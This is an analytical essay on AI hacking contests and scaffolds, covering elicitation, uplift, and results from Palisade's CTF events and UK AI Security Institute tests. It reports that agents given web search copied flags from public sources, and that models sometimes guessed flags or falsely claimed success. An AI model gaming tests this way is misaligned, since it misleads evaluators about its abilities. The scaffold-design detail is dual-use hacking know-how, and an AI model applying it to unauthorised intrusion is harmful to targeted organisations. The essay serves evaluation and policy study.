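# Do public AI hacking competitions help attackers by making winning methods public?

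## Capture-the-flag contests, scaffolds and the question of publication

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition. The organisers build systems with deliberate weaknesses and hide a secret string of text, the flag, in each one. A team that breaks into a system can read its flag and submit it for points. Researchers now also use these contests to measure how well AI models hack. Teams that enter an AI system write software around the model to improve its performance, and some of that software ends up on the public internet, where criminals can download it too.

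Most CTFs follow a "jeopardy" format, a board of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, web security and digital forensics. The contests can be very large. In the 2019 edition of picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs, 46,052 teams registered, 18,201 solved at least one of the 124 problems, and 13 solved all of them, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021). Universities teach with CTFs, and the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook have organised them to find recruits.

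In an easy challenge, the organiser might post a small file titled "The Baker's Note", with a hint that the baker slid every letter the same distance along the alphabet. The file contains one line, iodj{zdup_euhdg}. Players know that every flag in this contest starts with "flag", so the i must stand for f, three places back. Moving the other letters back three places gives flag{warm_bread}. The weakness is the cipher, which has only 25 possible settings.

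*Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, gathered 40 tasks from four professional competitions into a standard test for AI models. It rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. CTFs are appealing for AI testing partly because they offer a controlled environment and an objective criterion of success, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). An agent succeeds if the string it submits matches the flag, so nobody has to judge how well it hacked.

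### How an AI agent attempts a challenge

A language model on its own cannot open the baker's file, because it takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls, and that it can output a request to use a tool but needs other software to carry out the request. That software is the scaffold. It includes the prompts, tools, memory and planning loop that let the model act as an agent, plus whatever coordinates the work if there are several agents.

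On the baker's challenge, the scaffold first sends the model the title, the hint and a list of available tools, including a command line on an isolated computer. The model proposes listing the files in the folder. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the output with the record so far. The model now has a file name and proposes opening the file, so the scaffold opens it and sends back the scrambled line. The model writes a few lines of code to try all 25 shifts, the scaffold runs them, and one result is readable English. The model proposes submitting it, the scaffold sends it off, and the loop stops. Menders, one of the Cybench researchers, describes this cycle as an action-observation loop, which in a serious test runs inside a sealed-off container connected to the servers under attack.

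The loop is simple but leaves a lot of room for skill. Designers must decide how much of a very long output to return to the model, and what to do when a command hangs or the model keeps retrying a failed idea. They must also decide whether one agent should do everything or a coordinator should assign the ciphers to one copy and the websites to another. When the UK government's AI Security Institute advertised for scaffolds in 2024, it listed error handling, along with tools and prompting procedures, as part of a scaffold.

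Hugging Face separates the scaffolding (the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from) from the harness (the code that runs the loop), while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. For contests, it is more useful to let "scaffold" cover both parts, since an entrant builds them together and has little reason to publish one without the other.

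Anthropic also concludes that an agent's score measures the model and the harness working together. A poor score may therefore come from a weak model or from a clumsy scaffold around a strong one. Testers try to rule out a clumsy scaffold through elicitation, which Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, define as the art of extracting maximum task-specific performance from AI. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, embed the model in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another.

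An agent's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it solves a challenge with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which Anthropic and others write as pass@k. An agent that succeeds on one try in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A CTF team needs the flag only once, and an intruder often needs to get in only once. However, failed tries on a real network may set off alarms, while in most contests nobody is watching for them.

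### Score, description and code

What outsiders learn from a contest depends on what it makes public, and some materials are far more useful to an attacker than others.

The leaderboard shows how many flags an agent found, how long it took, and how it ranked against the human teams. A reader learns that a certain model can solve the challenges once a good team has built a scaffold around it. That knowledge is of some use to an attacker, but the leaderboard contains no code to run.

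A team may also describe its method in general terms. It might explain that its agent writes a plan before acting, keeps a list of dead ends and passes each category of puzzle to a specialist copy. A capable programmer could build something similar from that description, but it would take longer if much of the agent's performance came from weeks of small fixes that a summary would leave out, rather than from the idea itself.

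If a winning team publishes working code, anyone who downloads it can use the team's method without rebuilding or understanding it. Contest code may search for strings formatted like a flag and assume a small target with exactly one intended way in, so an attacker has to adapt it before it is much use against a company, but adapting a program is usually less work than writing one.

Releases do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. A full transcript of an agent's run, with every prompt, command and result, contains no program, yet it reveals much more than a summary does. Zhang and colleagues released their code and the details of all their runs. This kind of openness is long established in CTF contests. Cybench drew on challenges that contest organisers had published with detailed written solutions. But a written solution explains how to beat one puzzle that organisers built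 to be solved, while a scaffold is a general tool for attempting puzzles its authors have never seen.

### What the prize pays for

An elicitation bounty is a cash prize for whoever gets the highest performance from AI on a set task. Petrov and Volkov proposed the term after their employer, Palisade Research, ran AI tracks at two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025. The bounty produces a scaffold, or at least the knowledge of how to build one.

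In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to examine its software and pays those who report a weakness, with more money for more serious ones. The process usually runs in private, at least at first. In the procedure described in a 2023 report on bounties for AI safety by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the company sets out which systems are open to testing, the hacker files a report with the steps to reproduce the bug, and the company confirms it and pays. The company can then repair the flaw, after which the report loses most of its value to a criminal. A scaffold, by contrast, doesn't depend on a single flaw that a vendor could patch, so it keeps working against whatever weak systems remain.

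Other prizes reward new test tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offered contributors $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task they submitted, and had paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped taking submissions in November 2024. It told contributors to post nothing about their tasks on the public web, because a model trained on a task can pass it from memory. The rule had nothing to do with attackers. The term "evals bounty" covers both tests and scaffolds, and the AI Security Institute's 2024 programme paid for both. It offered £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task, and sought to buy or license scaffolds so that it would not underestimate the models it examined.

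### Uplift, and why it needs a comparison

Attackers hacked successfully long before scaffolds existed, so an attack that involves one does not show that the scaffold made a difference. That difference is called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster or more cheaply, than would otherwise be possible. This term is also used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory definitions, ranging from any gain in human performance that comes with access to AI to the change in performance between one version of a model and the next, which is how OpenAI occasionally uses the term.

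For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers a definition with a number in it:

efficacy uplift = expected probability of success with AI ÷ expected probability of success at baseline

The uplift a scaffold gives attackers depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose an intruder breaks into 10 of every 100 targets by hand and 15 of every 100 with a newly published scaffold. The uplift is 15/10, or 1.5. But if the same intruder could have broken into 14 with an older scaffold that was already free to download, the uplift from the new one is only 15/14, or about 1.07. Both figures are correct, but only the second bears on whether the new scaffold should have been published. Some AI companies write this kind of baseline into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold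 for dangerous hacking ability is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticises it for never saying how much uplift is material.

The ratio also leaves out volume. If a scaffold lets the intruder try 500 targets a month instead of 50, and the success rate stays at 10%, monthly break-ins rise from 5 to 50 while efficacy uplift stays at 1. The US cyber agency CISA reports greater speed and scale in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use packaged scaffolds to automate stages of an intrusion.

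Comparing attacks before and after a scaffold's release is a poor way to measure whether publication helps attackers. Models improve in the same months, and the attackers who pick up a new tool early may be more ambitious ones who would have done more damage anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends random assignment for this reason, so that chance decides who gets the AI. A laboratory can do that with volunteers on a practice network, but not with criminals, and once a scaffold is public, every attacker has access to it and there is no comparison group.

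Uplift is also not the same for everyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that, with biological weapons, states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest gain for them could matter more in absolute terms. It is unclear whether the smaller relative gain also applies to hacking; the cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* showed no strong relation between an attacker's ability and efficacy uplift.

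### The dilemma and the chain

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model to the public without special limits on hacking. Its testers use a basic scaffold and the model fails most of the challenges, so the company releases it. If the model would have solved them with a better scaffold, it is more dangerous than the company believed, and the first people to find out may be those who build that scaffold for their own purposes. The remedy is better elicitation, which in practice means building software that makes a model better at hacking.

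Zhang and colleagues acknowledged when they published Cybench that hacking agents can serve both those who test systems and those who attack them. They published anyway, arguing that their tests had revealed no significant risks and that openness would help security more than harm it. Their finding about risk applied to the models of the time, but a scaffold can be used with later models. Many scaffolds accept any model, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. In 2023, Rethink Priorities worried that the spread of harmful knowledge from open stress-testing might at some point outweigh the benefits.

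The same Rethink Priorities report warned that private submissions could hide striking examples of AI danger from the public. Secrecy also hinders science, because outsiders who have only a score cannot repeat the test, and so cannot tell whether a surprising result came from the model, the scaffold or a mistake.

For a public contest to help attackers by way of its winning methods, four things have to happen:

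1. The contest produces a better scaffold than would otherwise have existed.
2. Someone publishes the scaffold, or enough about it for others to rebuild it.
3. Attackers adopt it.
4. They do more harm with it than they would have done without it.

Any link in this chain can fail. A team may enter a scaffold it had already built to sell, so the contest advertised the tool but did not create it. A winner may keep the code private. Attackers may ignore a published scaffold because it is awkward to use outside a contest, or they may adopt it in place of an equally good tool. Evidence for one link is also weak evidence for the others. A police report that names a public scaffold supports the third link, that attackers used it, but does not establish where the scaffold came from or what the attackers would have used instead. No study appears to have traced a scaffold from a contest to the victims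 of attacks that used it and measured the difference it made.

Even proof that published code helps attackers would not settle whether to publish it. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them, and those testers can download the same code as attackers. Anyone deciding whether to release it has to weigh the extra harm from attackers against the break-ins it helps defenders prevent.

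## How contests reveal abilities that in-house tests miss

Much of the case for elicitation bounties rests on two episodes from 2024, though neither involved a contest. Each time, researchers reported low scores for AI models on hacking tasks, and another group then built a better scaffold and scored far higher on much the same tasks. Petrov and Volkov cite both episodes as evidence that one team's tests can badly underestimate a model.

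### Two low scores that did not last

In April 2024 Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a suite of security tests for language models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated small vulnerable programs at random, so that a model could not have memorised the answers, and asked for an input that would exploit each program. In the buffer overflow tests, each program set aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, and an input that was too long spilled into a number stored next to it. A model earned half marks for overwriting that number and full marks for setting it to the required value. The top score was 5% on these tests and 24% on a more varied set, advanced memory corruption. The researchers concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and, in their present state, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

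Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, objected that the tests were unrealistically difficult. In those tests, the model received a whole source file and had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a way to run short programs, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attempt had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The top scores rose to 100% and 76%.

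Those two figures combine the effect of the scaffold with the effect of extra tries. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt themselves, which makes it possible to separate the two for one model, GPT-4 Turbo:

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one try | 2% | 32% |
| Original prompt, 20 tries | 20% | 42% |
| Naptime, one try | 71% | 36% |
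| Naptime, 20 tries | 100% | 76% |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the scaffold. Repeating the original prompt 20 times earned only half marks, for inputs that happened to be about the right length. On memory corruption, Naptime barely helped unless the model could try repeatedly. Meta's crash detector also made the starting score too low. The right-hand column uses a better detector, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's one-try score from 16% to 32%. (The 24% in Meta's results belonged to a different model.) Some of the test programs also contained an accidental, much easier way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime and 20 tries fell from 76% to 55%.

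Weaker models gained much less on buffer overflows. With 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 19% to 21%. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26%, partly because the original prompt never mentioned finding or exploiting a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to do so, it reached 72%.

The other episode concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a student contest. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them, and Google DeepMind later got 24 out of 81 with Gemini 1.0. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024) started from the original scaffold. It allowed ten actions per task, showed the model only its last five exchanges and cut every output to 500 characters. They gave the model its full history and longer outputs, raised the limit to 30 turns, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and had it reason before each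 action and draft a plan partway through. These techniques were all well known. The agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with a stronger model doing the planning, and 92% with GPT-4o alone. Petrov and Volkov use the 92% figure and say the work took five weeks.

The rise from 40% to 92% compares different models on different lists of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, 12 of them because they relied on web resources that no longer existed. On the remaining 85, GPT-4o with the original scaffold solved 30% in one try and 50% in ten. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 50% with ten tries against 92% with five, which is still a large gain. Turtayev and colleagues also worried that the tasks had appeared in the models' training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy enough to answer almost at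 once. They suspected partial contamination but believed the improvement was real. GPT-4o had the same training data under the old scaffold, so contamination is a poor explanation for most of the difference.

Both cases are good reasons to treat any one team's score as a minimum, but they are weaker evidence that crowds help. Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, before Meta published its tests, and the InterCode result came from a small group at Palisade Research, which later ran the contests.

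### Palisade's two contests

Palisade held the first contest, AI vs. Humans, on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges for a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers used only challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They set the difficulty so that React&Plan, their agent from the InterCode project, would solve about half.

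Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge, and six of those were AI teams. Palisade ran two agents of its own.

| Agent in AI vs. Humans | Entered by | Solved, of 20 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Organisers | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | Frontier AI lab | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 |
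| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Organisers | 14 | 66 |

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) adds that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI came 20th as the fastest team to solve 19, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one. Hack The Box reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, while Petrov and Volkov list four of seven agents. No AI team solved the last challenge, which Hack The Box guessed required inspecting a program's memory while it ran or untangling heavily scrambled code.

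The agents kept pace with the best human teams. Some of those teams told Petrov and Volkov that they had worked so fast because they had years of professional-level competition behind them and knew the standard tricks. Because experts could recognise the twenty puzzles on sight, the contest was a limited test of how well an agent handles unfamiliar problems.

Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box event, was a harder test. It ran on 21–26 March with 62 challenges, and 8,129 teams with a total of 18,369 players registered. Palisade invited the AI teams from the previous week, but only CAI joined Palisade's own agents.

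| Agent in Cyber Apocalypse | Solved, of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

CAI finished in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov describe its result as top 10%, but that counts all registered teams, more than half of which solved nothing. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade's scaffold could not do properly.

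A public contest tests only the AI teams that choose to enter, and Palisade had difficulty recruiting them. It invited nine startups that build offensive AI, expecting them to want the publicity of beating most human hackers. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these firms already had customers or preferred to prove themselves in bug bounty rankings. One of three invited research groups accepted, as did one of two frontier AI labs. CAI's developers and three individuals volunteered without an invitation.

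### Turning a scoreboard into a time horizon

A team's rank depends on who else enters, so Petrov and Volkov also estimated a 50% time horizon, a measure they took from METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. They could not estimate this from AI vs. Humans because the agents solved nearly everything, but the agents failed often enough in Cyber Apocalypse to make an estimate possible.

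Hack The Box supplied the human times. For each challenge, the clock started when a participant first downloaded the files or launched the target system, and stopped when the participant submitted the flag. The median gave the challenge's length. METR's method then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the horizon, or the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β set to 1, an agent would have a 75% chance on a 20-minute challenge and a 25% chance on a three-hour one.

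The estimate was about one hour. Because anyone could enter, the human competitors ranged from beginners to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different portions of the leaderboard counted as "experts". The results stayed within the same order of magnitude, which is reassuring, but they could still differ severalfold.

The abstract describes the agents as able to solve one-hour challenges "reliably", but the method only shows that they succeed about half the time. The human times are also rough. If someone opens a challenge, goes to bed and finishes it the next morning, the recorded time includes the night, which makes the challenge look longer than it is. People who give up have no recorded time, which makes challenges look shorter than they are, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

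The one-hour figure also became outdated quickly. The AI Security Institute reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If hacking ability had grown at the same pace, one hour in March 2025 would have become more than 30 hours by December 2026.

### How much the crowd added

In AI vs. Humans, four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, the most any agent solved. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade wrote that this "highlights the power of crowdsourcing." But one of those four agents was their own entry, which was Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with instructions for solving CTF challenges. It finished one place behind CAI. Palisade could have run it on the same 20 challenges without inviting anyone and reported the same number of solves.

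The contest shows how much the choice of scaffold matters. Palisade's React&Plan agent solved 14 of 20 challenges, and its Claude Code agent solved 19. An in-house team that had tried only React&Plan would have reported a solve rate of 70% instead of 95%. Trying a second scaffold was enough to close that gap, though Palisade might not have tried one without a contest to run.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for inviting outsiders. Palisade's best agent solved 5 of 62 challenges and CAI solved 20, so a report based on Palisade's agents alone would have understated what AI could do by a factor of four. CAI's developers did not share Palisade's blind spot about external machines. But CAI was only one outside team, and Palisade knew what was wrong with its own scaffold and might have fixed it with a few more weeks of ordinary engineering. Nobody gave an in-house team and a group of outsiders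 the same model, tasks and working hours, so neither contest can separate the effect of a crowd from that of more effort.

The first step from contest to attack would be the prize leading someone to build a new scaffold, and it is unclear whether this one did. CAI's team reported about 500 hours of development. Even the entire prize pool would have paid only $15 an hour for that work, so the money is unlikely to have been the reason for building it. CAI was an existing project, and the contest gave it an audience. Imperturbable is a more plausible case of new work, since its developer spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and adjusting prompts for the contest's two categories. Small prizes may typically produce this kind of modest improvement to available software, tuned to the contest's puzzles.

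Petrov and Volkov write only a few lines about each design they cover, though they refer readers to fuller papers on CAI and React&Plan. They recommend more such contests, with modest public funding for prizes and coordination. They do not discuss whether attackers could use the winning methods.

### The UK government's bounty

A few months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had tried a different arrangement, a 2024 bounty that paid for scaffolds directly, with no leaderboard or rival teams. Applicants submitted proposals, and the institute's technical staff chose which ones should go ahead. The institute extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because interest was high. Successful applicants had to deliver working software by 15 March 2025 at the latest, and staff gave them feedback along the way. Those building tests rather than scaffolds also received £2,000 for computing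 costs.

The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour. At that rate, a project of CAI's size would cost £50,000 to £100,000, which is many times Palisade's prize pool and a more realistic price for getting a skilled team to build something new. The institute also wanted entries to run on Inspect, its own testing platform, so that staff could try the scaffolds on later models. A contest organiser may get only a score unless the rules require entrants to hand over their code.

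The programme focused more on autonomous systems, such as AIs that can copy themselves across the internet, than on hacking. It sought scaffolds for planning, execution and coding, including existing ones that the institute wanted rebuilt for Inspect. The institute does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether any scaffold it bought beat what its staff already had. Comparing the two would have been a fairly direct test of whether outsiders find abilities that in-house testers miss.

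### What contests can still show in late 2026

By 2026, people and AI agents were often competing on the same team. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers three years of its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security staff. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 event had a registered AI agent, as did 33 of the top 100. Only 54 teams had one, so most teams with agents ranked in the top 100. Agents held 2.7% of accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

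Across the whole contest, the median solve came 26 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that finished every challenge rose from two to 15. However, the challenges, the entrants and their preparation changed too. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* that Hack The Box's researchers acknowledged their findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better". Teams that were already strong may simply adopt new tools sooner.

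NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, allows a closer comparison because teams with and without AI faced the same 36 challenges. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, though one human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the overall gap probably reflects which teams chose to use it. A contest like this is a weaker test of what a model can do alone, but it may be closer to real attacks, where a person can direct the agent and correct its mistakes.

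In-house tests have also found very large gains in hacking ability without public contestants. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute attributed such gains partly to general progress in autonomy and programming rather than to training aimed at hacking.

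The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the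 institute's chief executive.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network during the test, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But the result still weakens the argument that testers need a crowd to notice that a leading model is dangerous, because the institute's staff noticed using their own equipment, before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. The models also built and repaired their own tools during the runs, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. If models can do that routinely, people who write scaffolds have less to add.

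Contests are still useful when it is unclear whether a model can pass a test. If a model already passes every time, a better scaffold can't raise its score, but harder tests remain. Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside teams might find ways to solve some of the other 140. They could also compete against live defenders, who were missing from Zero Energy, or try to reach the same result for less money.

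Older and cheaper models are perhaps the best subject for a contest. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with a better scaffold than the institute gave it. Open-weight models might also do better with better scaffolds, and developers cannot withdraw them after release. Project Naptime's results suggest that a weak model gains little from a complicated scaffold, but the models it tested date from 2024, and today's cheap models are far more capable. If a contest were held before an open-weight model's release, the developer would learn how capable the model is with a good scaffold. The winning scaffold would also be especially useful to criminals, who could run it with the same model once it was released.

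## How much a scaffold adds to a model

How much a winning scaffold helps a criminal depends on how much of the winning score came from the scaffold. If the same model could get similar results with a basic scaffold, publishing the winning code gives criminals little. Several groups have measured the scaffold's contribution by running one model in different scaffolds. Their results range from no clear gain to a gain of about 30 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from the tasks they chose.

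### What the parts are for

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read through 200 failed runs by five AI agents. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or a piece of knowledge, got a command wrong, or misread the result. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but handled the task badly, for example by losing track of a password it had found earlier, putting all its effort into one approach, or exploring without ever attacking.

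Better tool access fixes many of the mistakes models make with commands. The scaffold can give the model precise instructions for each tool, check a command before running it and return the output in a tidy form. When Deng and colleagues gave an older agent, PentestGPT, the tool instructions it had lacked, its score on 104 web security challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

Adding more tools and reference material does not always help. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source scaffolds and found that one scored about the same with fewer tools. When a specialised tool was missing, the model wrote a short program to do the job, though this worked less well on hard tasks. Six scaffolds came with a library of hacking knowledge, and three of those scored much better after the researchers removed it. The retrieved notes often did not match the target and misled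 the agent.

Planning is meant to help agents that commit to an approach too early or never commit to one. The scaffold keeps a list or tree of possible approaches and uses it to choose what to try next. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, an agent that also estimates how hard each approach will be, based on the steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, past failures and how much text the model is handling. The agent drops an approach that still looks very hard after three attempts. Adding these estimates cut the rate of failures caused by the agent losing its way from 58% to 27%.

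Memory matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, and its accuracy drops well before it reaches that limit. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the text reached 60% of the limit, and to 61% at 80%. A scaffold can record discovered machines and passwords in a separate database and show the model only the entries it needs for the current step. If several agents work together, they can share the database, so one agent can use a password that another found.

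Agents working in parallel can investigate more of a target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) built ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervisor starts a new sub-agent whenever a scan finds something promising, with as many as eight working at once. One human professional in the study noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. Extra agents are less useful on smaller targets. Peng and colleagues found that three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks.

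The last part is checking, which catches false claims of success. Eight of the 13 scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag at least once, often because the agent mistook some other string for the real one. Petrov and Volkov report that in Palisade's first contest, the developer of Imperturbable adjusted the prompts to stop the model from guessing flags from the puzzle's theme. A contest server rejects a wrong flag immediately, but an agent on a real network may treat an unfinished task as complete and stop working.

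### Separating the scaffold from the budget

To measure what a scaffold contributes, testers have to change the scaffold and nothing else:

scaffold's contribution = score(model, new scaffold, tasks, budget) − score(model, old scaffold, tasks, budget)

The budget includes the number of attempts, the running time and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Suppose an agent with an old scaffold has a 40% chance of solving each task in one try. A new scaffold scores 64%, but it makes two tries at each task and submits whichever one works. Two tries with the old scaffold would also have scored 64%, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the whole improvement comes from the extra try.

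This problem affects one of the most striking results about cheap improvements. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small amount of computing and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 tasks from the InterCode-CTF set, where it started with a 58% success rate in a single try. They then tested five kinds of improvement:

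- making repeated attempts at the same task
- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model further on 33 of its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow, using practice tasks to compare versions

With eight hours on a high-end chip, costing less than $36, the best method, rewriting the instructions, improved on the starting score of 58% by more than 40%, which would take it above 81%. However, the starting score allowed one try and the improved score allowed several. If every task had a 58% chance of success, a second try alone would bring the total to 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reaching that total would take more tries, but repetition could still account for much of the gain. Rewriting the instructions also did better than repeating the attempt, which is the fairer comparison, so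 the scaffold did contribute something, though less than the full 40%.

The distinction may not matter much to an attacker, who gets the improvement for $36 either way. It matters more for deciding whether to publish a scaffold, because attackers do not need anyone's code to run an agent several times.

Larger token budgets have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute reports that success on its narrow hacking tasks rose steadily with the budget, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Some took as many as 50 million. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern on two simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular conclude that testers need large token budgets to understand the hacking abilities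 of recent models. The scaffold still affects how much a larger budget helps. Wei and colleagues found that their agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and such runs wasted extra turns.

A new tool can also raise a score by giving the agent access to the answers. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing agent, and its score on old CTF challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Across 180 challenges and three models, that is about 62 extra solves. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from a public source. Cheating could therefore account for nearly the whole improvement.

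Small differences between scaffolds may be noise. Software engineering has better data on this than hacking, because developers have submitted many combinations of model and scaffold to SWE-bench, a public test of fixing bugs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) calculates that a typical model's scores varied by 15.6 percentage points depending on the scaffold. When developers resubmitted the same model and scaffold, the typical difference was 5.4 points. One combination solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three submissions, perhaps because the scaffold had changed between submissions.

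How much a scaffold adds depends on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that on some tests, changing the scaffold substantially changes how the models rank, and that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concludes that the effects of the scaffold and the model cannot be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits which solutions are possible and the model determines how well it uses them.

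### Development hours and contest scores

In Palisade's first contest, CAI (about 500 hours of development), Imperturbable (17 hours) and off-the-shelf Claude Code each scored 19 out of 20.

The contest was too easy to show whether the other 483 hours were wasted, because even a far better scaffold could have solved only one more challenge. CAI's developers may have spent much of their time on features that these puzzles didn't test. The entrants did not all have to use the same model, so a stronger model could have made up for a weaker scaffold. The result does show that a near-perfect score on short puzzles in two categories did not require 500 hours of work.

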